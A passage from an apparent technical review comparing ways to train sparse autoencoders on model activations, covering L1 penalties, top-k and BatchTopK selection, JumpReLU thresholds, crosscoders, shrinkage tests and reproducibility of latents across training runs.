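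- Decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder subtracts b from the activation, multiplies the result by a matrix and adds a constant for each latent. The ReLU then sets negative values to zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary directions dⱼ. Training adjusts the encoder matrix and W_dec together over billions of tokens. The trained encoder computes the weights for an input in one pass, whereas a Lasso solver has to run an optimisation for each input.

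An autoencoder can halve its L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction. Developers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1, much as they standardise features for the Lasso.

### A new training run for each λ

Trying another penalty strength for a sparse autoencoder means training another model, whereas for a Lasso it can take a fraction of a second. Gao and colleagues tried five values of λ between 0.0017 and 0.017, combined with four learning rates, for their L1 baselines on GPT-2 small. Each run made eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens.

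With an L1 penalty, the developer can measure the average number of active latents per token only after training, and it may not be the number they wanted. When Gao and colleagues compared methods at an average of 128 active latents, they had to interpolate between the trained L1 models because they could not set the number precisely.

### Selecting latents during training

Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the penalty. Their autoencoder uses the same matrix W for encoding and decoding, and each training step works as follows:

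1. Compute a value for every latent, z = Wᵀx + b.
2. Keep the k largest values and set the others to zero.
3. Reconstruct the input as x̂ = Wz + b′, where b′ is another constant vector, and measure the squared error.
4. Use the error to adjust the weights of the k selected latents only.

Makhzani and Frey tested this on small images of handwritten digits and toys. Gao and colleagues adapted it to language models and scaled it up to 16 million latents for GPT-4. Their encoder and decoder have separate matrices:

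- Encoder: z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))
- Decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖²

Suppose the encoder computes 1.5, 0.9, 0.7 and −0.2 for four latents, and k is 2. The first two values pass through unchanged and the others become zero, so the reconstruction is b + 1.5d₁ + 0.9d₂. The loss has no L1 term to shrink the 1.5 or the 0.9. If fewer than k values are positive, a ReLU can set the negative ones to zero, so k is the maximum number of active latents. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which applies top-k autoencoders to a vision model, includes this ReLU in the encoder.

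Cutting a finished explanation to two features would also keep the first two values, but d₁ and d₂ would have been learned for use alongside many other directions. With top-k training, the error from leaving out the third latent immediately changes the first two. Over many inputs, the dictionary moves towards directions that reconstruct well in groups of k.

In Makhzani and Frey's experiments on digit images, the latents learned small local details with k = 100. With k = 40, they learned longer pen strokes, since each had to account for more of the image. Gao and colleagues also found that latents depend on the k used in training. When they changed k after training, allowing slightly more latents still reduced the error, but allowing many more made it substantially worse because the extra latents had not been trained to contribute to a reconstruction that used so many.

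Gao and colleagues found that training with a weak L1 penalty and then keeping only the k largest activations sometimes gave a lower error than training with a penalty strong enough to reach the same number of active features. The same was true of prediction B earlier.

### Can one pass find the right latents?

The encoder chooses latents from a single matrix multiplication, without comparing sets of them. Makhzani and Frey prove that this is enough if the directions overlap very little. Let μ be the largest absolute inner product between any two directions, each of length 1, and suppose the input is an exact sum of k directions with strengths from z₁, the largest, down to zₖ. Overlap can lower the weakest active latent's value to zₖ − kμz₁ and raise an inactive latent's value to kμz₁. The k largest values therefore belong to the right latents if

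kμ ≤ zₖ / (2z₁)

With ten active latents, the weakest half as strong as the strongest, μ can be at most 0.025.

Dictionaries for language models have too many directions in too few dimensions to meet this condition at typical values of k. Among any 131,072 directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, at least two must overlap by 0.036 or more. Even if all the active latents are equally strong, the guarantee then holds for at most 13 active latents, and Gao and colleagues often used 32. The encoder may still select the right latents, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

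### What top-k selection improves

Gao and colleagues found that, on GPT-2 small, top-k autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately than L1 autoencoders with the same number of active latents. The advantage grew with dictionary size.

Reconstruction error alone does not show whether the latents correspond to anything the network uses, and nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check them against. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) avoids this problem by using a small artificial network that compresses 32 known features into eight numbers. The network represents 22 of the features well and drops the rest. Bal trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's activations, three for each setting, and counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, ignoring sign, with a direction in the autoencoder's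 dictionary.

| Setting | Average active latents | Squared error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| Top-k, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| Top-k, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| Top-k, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| Top-k, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

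Top-k selection gives a lower error than the L1 penalty at every comparable number of active latents, and the developer knows that number in advance. But the autoencoder with the lowest error, at k = 13, recovers the fewest features. With many active latents, an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations from combinations of directions that do not match the features, so replacing the penalty with top-k selection does not help recover the features if k is too large.

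Even the 100% at k = 4 overstates how well the latents work. When Bal presented each of the 22 features alone, two never activated their matching latents. Each of these two features pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction to another feature and shared that feature's latent, which cannot take a negative value.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, judge that L1 training learns more consistent latents across training runs than top-k, although top-k gives the better trade-off between error and sparsity. They point out that both methods need tuning, since top-k still requires choosing k.

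### Testing for shrinkage

Suppose an activation consists of one concept at strength 1, and the autoencoder has learned its direction. If z is the strength the autoencoder assigns to the concept, the loss with the L1 penalty is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, z is half the true strength, even though z = 1 would reconstruct the activation perfectly. This is soft thresholding again, with a threshold of λ/2 because the squared error has no factor of ½.

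To test for this in trained autoencoders, Gao and colleagues recorded which latents were active for each input and froze that selection along with the decoder. They then re-optimised only the sizes of the active values, keeping them non-negative, to minimise the squared error. This is the refitting step from earlier, applied to activations instead of regression weights. If the penalty had pushed the values down, refitting should raise them. On average, the values rose in the L1 autoencoders but not in the top-k ones.

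Bal repeated the test in 2026 on 5,000 held-out activations from the artificial network, using one L1 and one top-k autoencoder with similar counts.

| Autoencoder | Average active latents | Reduction in squared error | Average change in active values |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
| Top-k, k = 4 | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

Bal describes the first result as closing 91% of the L1 autoencoder's reconstruction gap, the difference between its output and the original activations. Shrinkage probably does not account for all of that, because refitting also removed 65% of the top-k autoencoder's error. An encoder that computes every value in one pass makes some too large and others too small, and refitting corrects those errors too. The last column is better evidence of shrinkage, because errors in both directions largely cancel in the average, while a penalty pushes every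 value down.

It is less clear how much of top-k's advantage comes from avoiding shrinkage. If Bal's two autoencoders started from the average errors in the larger comparison, refitting would reduce the L1 error to about 0.0013 and the top-k error to about 0.0037. The L1 autoencoder would then be more accurate, so its choice of latents was not the problem. But when Gao and colleagues refitted autoencoders on language model activations, this closed only part of the gap between L1 and top-k. Their larger models are a better guide to practice, because Bal's activations have only eight dimensions and four latents with freely adjusted sizes can cover half of them.

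Shrinkage also matters when researchers use activations to choose which latents to study. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained top-k autoencoders on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that can reason at length before answering. It lowered k from 200 to 20 early in training, then ranked the latents by their total activation over a body of text.

An L1 penalty could reverse such a ranking. Suppose one latent is active on 1,000 tokens at a strength of 1 and another on 100 tokens at a strength of 9, so their total activations are 1,000 and 900. If the penalty lowers every active value by 0.25, the totals become 750 and 875, and the second latent ranks higher.

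### Separating the switch from the size

Like top-k selection, a separate activation threshold can avoid shrinkage. An ordinary ReLU encoder uses the same number to determine whether a latent is active and how strongly. Suppose a latent has a value of 2.0 when its concept is present and 0.3 when the concept is absent, because of overlap with other directions. To keep the latent inactive when the concept is absent, the encoder has to subtract 0.3, which also lowers the 2.0 to 1.7. A separate threshold of 0.5 would remove the false activation and leave the 2.0 unchanged.

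*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) splits the encoder into a gate that switches each latent on or off and a second part that estimates the latent's size. The two parts share most of their weights, and the L1 penalty applies only to the gate.

A small change in the weights usually leaves a switch on or off as before, so gradient descent cannot train it directly. The penalty therefore applies to the positive values that the gate computes before switching. A second reconstruction, made directly from those values, trains the gate to detect concepts that are present. Its error does not update the decoder, so the penalty does not distort the dictionary through this reconstruction.

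The gated version still controls the number of active latents through λ, so the developer has to train several autoencoders and count the active latents in each. At many of the sites tested, in language models with up to 7 billion parameters, it needed about half as many active latents as the L1 baseline for similar fidelity. The baselines had 50% more latents in total to compensate for the extra computation in gated training.

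To test whether the gain came only from removing shrinkage, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a trained L1 autoencoder for a one-layer language model, froze its directions, and trained a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the gain. This result and Gao and colleagues' refitting result suggest that an L1 penalty also makes autoencoders for language models learn worse directions, which correcting the sizes afterwards cannot fix.

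### A learned threshold for each latent

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, use a single encoder with a learned threshold θⱼ for each latent. As in Schrodi and colleagues' concept selector, JumpReLU applies the threshold without shrinking the values above it. The loss penalises the number of active latents directly:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

If the directions do not overlap, leaving out a latent with value z adds z² to the squared error and reduces the penalty by λ. Keeping the latent therefore lowers the total loss when z² is greater than λ, so the best threshold is √λ. With λ = 0.25, the autoencoder drops values below 0.5 and keeps the others at full size. This is hard thresholding, whereas an L1 penalty would lead to soft thresholding.

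The thresholds are hard to train directly because the count for a single input has no useful gradient. The loss averaged over many inputs does change smoothly with the threshold, because a few inputs always lie close to it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate that average change from the inputs whose values fall within a narrow window around the threshold. The threshold rises if these borderline activations reduce the error by less than λ on average, and falls if they reduce it by more.

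With this loss, the count again depends on λ and the data. When the developer has a particular count in mind, Rajamanoharan and colleagues offer a different penalty:

λ(‖z‖₀ / target − 1)²

If the target is 50, the penalty is 0.04λ for an input that activates 60 latents and λ for one that activates 100. On one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, with λ set to 1, the average counts were close to their targets, and the error was about the same as with the ordinary penalty at similar counts. But the thresholds are the same for every input, so an autoencoder that averages 50 active latents can use 20 for one token and 90 for another.

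Gao and colleagues note that a top-k encoder without a constant for each latent can be seen as a JumpReLU whose threshold changes with each input so that exactly k latents pass. In tests on Gemma 2 9B with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as faithfully as top-k at the same average number of active latents, and more faithfully than the gated version. Five people rated 405 latents without knowing which of the three types each came from, and found the types about equally interpretable. A developer can therefore choose between JumpReLU and top-k largely by whether the limit on active latents should apply on average or to every token.

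### When the penalty invents a difference between models

L1 training can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about what a model has learned. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two related models at once, such as a language model before and after it is trained as a chat assistant. Each latent has one activation but two directions, one for each model. If a latent's direction in the original model has almost no length, researchers would naturally conclude that chat training introduced the concept.

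In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared the original and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They found that an L1 crosscoder made many concepts look specific to the chat model when both models had them, and traced these errors to two effects of the L1 penalty.

In the first, called complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a concept's weaker direction. The crosscoder's L1 penalty multiplies each activation by the combined length of its two directions. Suppose a concept has strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.2 in the original, and the crosscoder reproduces these as u and v. For this concept, the loss is

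(1.0 − u)² + (0.2 − v)² + λ(u + v)

Each strength goes through soft thresholding separately, with a threshold of λ/2. If λ is 0.5, u is 0.75 and v is zero. The concept is weaker in the original model, but the crosscoder shows it as missing.

The second effect, latent decoupling, can occur even if a concept is equally strong in both models. One shared latent with a strength of 1 in each model has a penalty of 2λ. Two separate latents, one for each model, have a penalty of λ each, so the L1 penalty does not favour the shared latent. If the crosscoder learns the separate latents, one of them looks specific to the chat model. A limit on the number of active latents does favour sharing, because a shared latent adds only one to the count.

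Minder and colleagues checked suspicious latents with a least-squares fit, similar to the shrinkage test. They held a latent's activations and chat direction fixed and calculated the scaling factor for that direction that best explained the original model's activations. A factor well above zero means the original model has the concept too. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, a form of top-k selection that sets the budget for a whole batch of inputs, and found far fewer false differences. The latents that still appeared specific to the chat model included several related to refusing requests and one that responded to false information.

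## What a fixed budget costs in sparse autoencoders, and methods that combine both controls

A top-k autoencoder uses the same number of latents for every input, although some inputs need more than others. Suppose k is 2 and the encoder computes these values for two tokens:

| Token | Four largest values |
|---|---|
| a comma | 3.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 |
| "Toronto" | 2.0, 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 |

If the directions do not overlap, the second latent in the comma's list lowers the squared error by only 0.4², or 0.16, while the third latent for "Toronto", which the budget keeps off the list, would lower it by 1.44.

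### Sharing the budget across a batch

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the budget to a whole batch of inputs. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the encoder values for all n inputs in the batch.
2. Pool these values, keep the n × k largest and set the rest to zero.
3. Reconstruct each input from whichever of its latents remain, and use the squared error to adjust the weights.

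For the two tokens above, the shared budget is four. BatchTopK keeps 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.2, which gives the comma one latent and "Toronto" three. Bussmann and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens, so with k = 32 they kept 131,072 values per batch.

This selection makes a token's active latents depend on the other tokens in its batch, which would be awkward in an explanation. After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a single threshold, which they set by averaging the smallest positive values kept in each of several batches. If those values are 1.2, 1.0 and 1.1, the threshold is 1.1, and every latent above it keeps its full value. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats this switch as part of the method.

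The threshold doesn't limit how many latents an individual input can activate. A token with values of 1.5, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.15 now has five active latents, and a token whose values are all below 1.1 has none. In one of Bussmann and colleagues' autoencoders, some inputs activated a single latent and others more than 80. The start-of-text marker, which carries little information, activated the fewest.

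Even the average number of active latents can differ from the target. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained a BatchTopK autoencoder with k = 140 on one collection of images and tested it on another, where an average of 152.8 latents were active. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, a target of 160 gave an average of 150.6.

*Priors in Time* (2025) treats top-k selection as a separate penalty strength for each input, adjusted until exactly k latents remain, and BatchTopK as one penalty strength for the whole batch. For directions that do not overlap, a threshold of 1.1 is equivalent to a fixed penalty of 1.21 per active latent. BatchTopK therefore resembles a tuned penalty on the number of active latents, except that the developer chooses the average number and training finds the threshold.

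With the same average number of active features, BatchTopK reconstructed activations from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B more accurately than top-k. It also reconstructed them more accurately than JumpReLU, but on Gemma, inserting JumpReLU's reconstructions into the model harmed its predictions less at two of the three averages tested. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) used BatchTopK to find kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. They chose it because they could set the average directly instead of tuning an L1 penalty.

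### Predicting k for each input

BatchTopK gives more latents to inputs with many large values. Stępień and colleagues object that these values may be redundant, so such inputs do not necessarily need more latents. Their method, SoftSAE, trains a small additional network to predict a budget for each input, between zero and a chosen maximum.

Ordinary top-k selection gives this network no useful gradient. During most of training, SoftSAE therefore multiplies each latent by a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to the predicted budget. A penalty discourages the average budget from exceeding a target. Near the end of training, SoftSAE rounds each budget to a whole number and switches to ordinary top-k. It gave small budgets to images of one object on a plain background and large budgets to images with text or several objects.

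The results on Gemma 2 2B, with a target of 80, were mixed:

| Method | Average active latents | Variance explained | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 80.0 | 88.2% | 0.159 |
| BatchTopK | 75.6 | 88.2% | 0.116 |
| SoftSAE | 74.4 | 87.4% | 0.093 |
| Matryoshka | 75.0 | 86.9% | 0.015 |

Absorption is a failure in which a latent for a general concept stays inactive because a more specific latent has taken over part of its role. SoftSAE showed less absorption than top-k and BatchTopK, but much more than Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size and control sparsity with BatchTopK. SoftSAE also took about six hours to train, compared with two and a half for the others.

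*AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) instead uses a language model's ratings of text complexity to set k. GPT-4.1-mini rated passages from 0 to 10, and the researchers trained a linear regression to predict the rating from the activations of the model under study. A formula converts the predicted rating into k, which in one example ranged from 103 for the simplest text to 394 for the most complex. Yao and colleagues report better reconstruction than fixed-sparsity methods across ten language models. But a passage's complexity is only a rough guide to how many concepts are present at one token, and the developer still has to choose the smallest and largest k.

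*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) removes k. If the active directions are nearly orthogonal, the squares of the latents' values should add up to roughly the squared length of the original activation, so the method selects latents until the two match. On GPT-2 it matched or outperformed top-k and BatchTopK, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) note in *Sparse but Wrong* that it seems to produce far more active latents than researchers usually consider practical.

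BatchTopK is the best supported of these methods. It needs no extra network or complexity ratings. In Stępień and colleagues' own tests on Gemma, with targets from 20 to 80, it explained slightly more variance than SoftSAE while using only one or two more active latents.

### Latents that stop learning

Training on the reconstruction error adjusts only the selected latents, so a latent that never ranks among the k largest can remain unused, or "dead".

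The usual remedy for dead latents is an extra loss term. Bussmann and colleagues train the dead latents with the largest values, usually 512 of them, to reconstruct the error that the selected latents leave. They typically give this term a weight of 1/32. With a similar term, the ordinary top-k autoencoders in *Beyond the Hard Budget* had at most 200 dead latents out of 8,192, and often fewer than 25. L1 penalties can also kill latents, so dead latents alone are not a strong reason to avoid a fixed k.

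A latent can also have the right direction and still not be selected. In one poorly performing autoencoder, Bal found that 17 of 22 known features had a closely matching latent that never activated when the feature was present. Bal attributes some of these failures to competition from other latents and the rest to pairs of features that point in opposite directions.

### One autoencoder for several budgets

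Raising or lowering k after training can cause problems. Gao and colleagues found that keeping many more latents than in training increased the error. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, trained autoencoders with k = 128 and then kept only 64 or 32 latents per token. Many latents became almost dead, activating less than once in 100,000 tokens. A latent that usually ranks 100th may be useful at k = 128, but it is usually dropped when only the top 32 are kept.

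Their solution, HierarchicalTopK, trains one autoencoder for every budget up to K. Let x̂ⱼ be the reconstruction from the j largest latents. The loss is the average error over all the budgets:

(1/K) Σⱼ ‖x − x̂ⱼ‖²

The largest latent now has to give the best reconstruction it can by itself, the second largest has to improve on that reconstruction, and so on. Each reconstruction adds one latent to the one before, so a running total produces all of them in a single pass. A training step took 10.1 milliseconds, compared with 9.9 for an equally optimised version of ordinary top-k.

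On Gemma 2 2B, this single autoencoder matched or outperformed top-k and BatchTopK autoencoders trained separately for 32, 64 and 128 latents. Its latents scored almost as well on an automated interpretability test at k = 128 as at k = 32, whereas ordinary autoencoders trained with larger budgets tended to score worse. Balagansky and colleagues tested only one language model and did not ask people to judge the latents. Still, the method lets a developer choose the length of the list after training, and the ten-latent list always contains the five-latent one.

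### When k is too small for the data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a wrong k changes what the latents represent, though researchers often treat k as a free choice between shorter feature lists and lower error.

For example, suppose the data contain two features, P and Q, with perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 when present. Half of the inputs contain P alone and half contain both, but the budget allows only one active latent per input. If that latent represents P exactly, the squared error is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, an average of 0.5. If it instead points along a mixture, 0.85 of P plus 0.53 of Q, the errors are about 0.28 and 0.11, an average of 0.19. Training for low error therefore favours the mixture, although the latent no longer represents either feature cleanly.

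Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial data with five features, of which two were active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an average budget of 2 learned all five correctly. They then initialized another autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an average budget of 1.8. The latents for the other four features moved away from that solution, and each came to include some of the first feature. When the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were active, the four latents came to include a negative amount of it.

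A larger test had 50 features, with an average of 11 active. At a budget of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true features, so choosing by error alone would reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the budget is too small, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error.

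A budget of 18 also produced mixed latents, but many remained correct, whereas a budget of 5 affected all of them. Lowering the budget from 20 to 11 during training recovered the features, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not, because the autoencoder could not fully undo the mixtures it had already learned.

Too large a budget can still seriously harm recovery. In Bal's artificial network, the 22 well-represented features are each present 5% of the time, so an input contains 1.1 of them on average. Even the smallest budget, 4, was well above that, which fits the earlier finding that recovery fell as k increased.

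Nobody knows the true number of active features in a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead measure how much the dictionary directions overlap, by averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs. Mixing the same feature into several latents makes their directions more similar, so a high average suggests that features are being mixed. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the correct budget.

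They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, overlap rose sharply when the average number of active latents fell below about 200. Small groups of latents were also most useful for classifying text at roughly that number, in a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. Many published autoencoders use fewer than 100 active latents, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too few. The overlap measure is better at ruling out budgets that are too small than at finding the best one, since in one layer of Gemma it barely changed over a wide range of budgets.

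Someone who wants a short explanation may want to read only ten latents, but these results show that training with k = 10 can make each one harder to interpret. Training with a larger k and displaying only the strongest latents avoids this problem but leaves some contributions off the list.

### Which latents recur across training runs

Two training runs on the same data can learn different latents because they start from different random weights. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that an L1 penalty makes the most important latents far more reproducible. They measured a latent's importance by how much a language model's predictions worsened when they set that latent to zero. They counted a latent as reproduced if another run learned a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

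The table gives the average percentage of the 50 most important latents that two runs shared. "Variance in one direction" is the share of the activations' variance along their most variable direction.

| Model | Variance in one direction | Top-k | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
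| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.9% | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.4% | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.7% | 10 | 18 | 26 | 15 | 97 |
| Pythia 160M | 93.4% | 9 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87 | 96.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 90 | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 |

Delisle and Tan trace the low figures to massive activations, extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few tokens. These values concentrate the variance in one direction. An autoencoder has to reproduce that direction accurately to get a low error, but it can do so in many ways.

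Suppose an activation has a strength of 10 along the dominant direction. One latent pointing in that direction can represent it with a value of 10. Two latents can also represent it if they point 60 degrees away on opposite sides, each with a value of 10. Each contributes 5 along the dominant direction, and their sideways parts cancel. Top-k selection treats the two solutions equally as long as both fit the budget. The L1 norm is 10 for the first and 20 for the second, so an L1 penalty favours the single latent.

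Another run might use a pair whose sideways parts lie in a different dimension. Directions from the two pairs would then have a cosine similarity of only 0.25, so none of these latents would count as shared. Each would also look very important, because removing it leaves its partner's sideways part uncancelled. In this example, the resulting squared error is 100, as large as if the autoencoder had left out the signal.

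To test the explanation, Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to top-k autoencoders for GPT-2. Sharing among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the average number of active latents fell only from 64.0 to 63.5. The error outside the dominant direction barely changed. The number of partly aligned latents rose from about 65 to 1,307 per run, although the simple example would suggest that the penalty replaces them with a single aligned one. The proportion of them shared between runs also rose, from 3% to 72%, so the penalty seems to work mainly by leading different runs to similar combinations.

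The exceptions broadly fit the proposed cause. The two Gemma models have less variance in the dominant direction, and their important latents recur fairly often under every method. In Llama, the extreme values occur mainly at the start of a text, so the latents that reproduce them account for less of the total importance. Gated autoencoders give widely varying results, and their L1 penalty applies to the gates rather than to the values used in the reconstruction. Adding a penalty on those values raised sharing for GPT-2 from 11% to 98%.

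Massive activations do not explain the whole advantage of L1. Across the entire GPT-2 dictionary, runs shared 78% of their latents with L1 and 47% with top-k. After Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the training data, the figures were 82% and 44%. They tuned the L1 penalty towards an average of 64 active latents, but the autoencoders' actual averages ranged from 49 to 74.

Latents that recur across runs can still be wrong, because a penalty can bias every run in the same way. A developer can also make the most important top-k latents reproducible without a penalty. Delisle and Tan subtracted the dominant component before training and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the proportion of the top 50 latents shared across runs to between 73% and 99.5%. Developers can get a similar effect with an existing autoencoder by excluding latents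 partly aligned with that component's direction from the importance ranking.

### Penalising values before the cut

Delisle and Tan's combined method penalises the latents that top-k selection keeps. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini instead apply penalties to the encoder's values before the cut. They test two, each added to the reconstruction error with a strength λ:

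- L1 on the unselected values: ‖m ⊙ (a − z)‖₁
- Ratio of norms: ‖m ⊙ a‖₁ / ‖m ⊙ a‖₂

Here a contains the encoder's values after a ReLU, and z contains the same values after top-k selection. The mask m is 1 for latents that top-k selects for at least one input in the batch and 0 for others, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The ratio's denominator is the square root of the sum of squares.

Suppose the values after the ReLU are 1.5, 0.9, 0.7 and 0, with k = 2 and all four latents in the mask. The first penalty is 0.7, the size of the one positive value that top-k does not select. It pushes that value towards zero without shrinking the 1.5 or the 0.9. In ordinary top-k training, the reconstruction error does not affect the 0.7, so the latent can come close to being selected on many inputs that have little to do with its main concept.

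The second penalty is 3.1 / 1.88, or about 1.65. Its square, 2.7, is a rough measure of how many latents the signal is spread over, since n equal values give exactly n. The penalty falls when a few values grow relative to the rest, but not when all values shrink by the same factor, because that leaves the ratio unchanged.

The mask protects latents that no input in the batch selects. The reconstruction error does not adjust these latents, so without the mask a penalty would push their values down unopposed. In one test with k = 32, removing the mask from the first penalty raised the number of dead latents from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

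Jacquier and colleagues trained these autoencoders on the outputs of three image models, using two datasets and k values of 32, 64 and 128. They measured each latent's monosemanticity, the average similarity of the images that activate it, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly. The table gives results for ImageNet with k = 64.

| Image model | Top-k alone | With L1 on unselected values | With ratio penalty |
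|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.464 | 0.505 | 0.483 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.576 | 0.591 | 0.575 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.289 |

The first penalty improved monosemanticity in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and k, and never reduced the variance explained by more than 0.1 percentage points. The ratio penalty usually gave smaller gains in monosemanticity but increased the variance explained in every combination. The similarity scores come from the same image models that the autoencoders decompose, so ImageNet's human labels are a useful check. For the supervised model with k = 32, the first penalty raised the average share of a latent's activating images that belonged to its most common class from 24% to 38%.

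When Jacquier and colleagues used a full L1 penalty, which also penalises the selected values, reconstruction deteriorated much faster as λ increased, and the best monosemanticity was lower. This supports leaving the selected values unpenalised.

Both penalties also made the autoencoders in *Beyond the Hard Budget* less dependent on the k used in training. For CLIP, keeping more than k latents increased the error of the ordinary top-k autoencoder, but the error barely changed with either penalty. With fewer than k latents, only the ratio penalty helped, because it had concentrated more of the signal in the largest values.

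The developer again has to tune λ. The values selected for the ratio penalty ranged from 0.0002 to 0.02 across models, datasets and budgets, although monosemanticity improved over a broad range of values in every case tested. But λ no longer sets the number of active latents, provided it is not too large. With Delisle and Tan's penalty and a budget of 64 in Pythia 1.4B, a strength of 0.1 left an average of about 63 latents active, while a strength of 10 left only eight.
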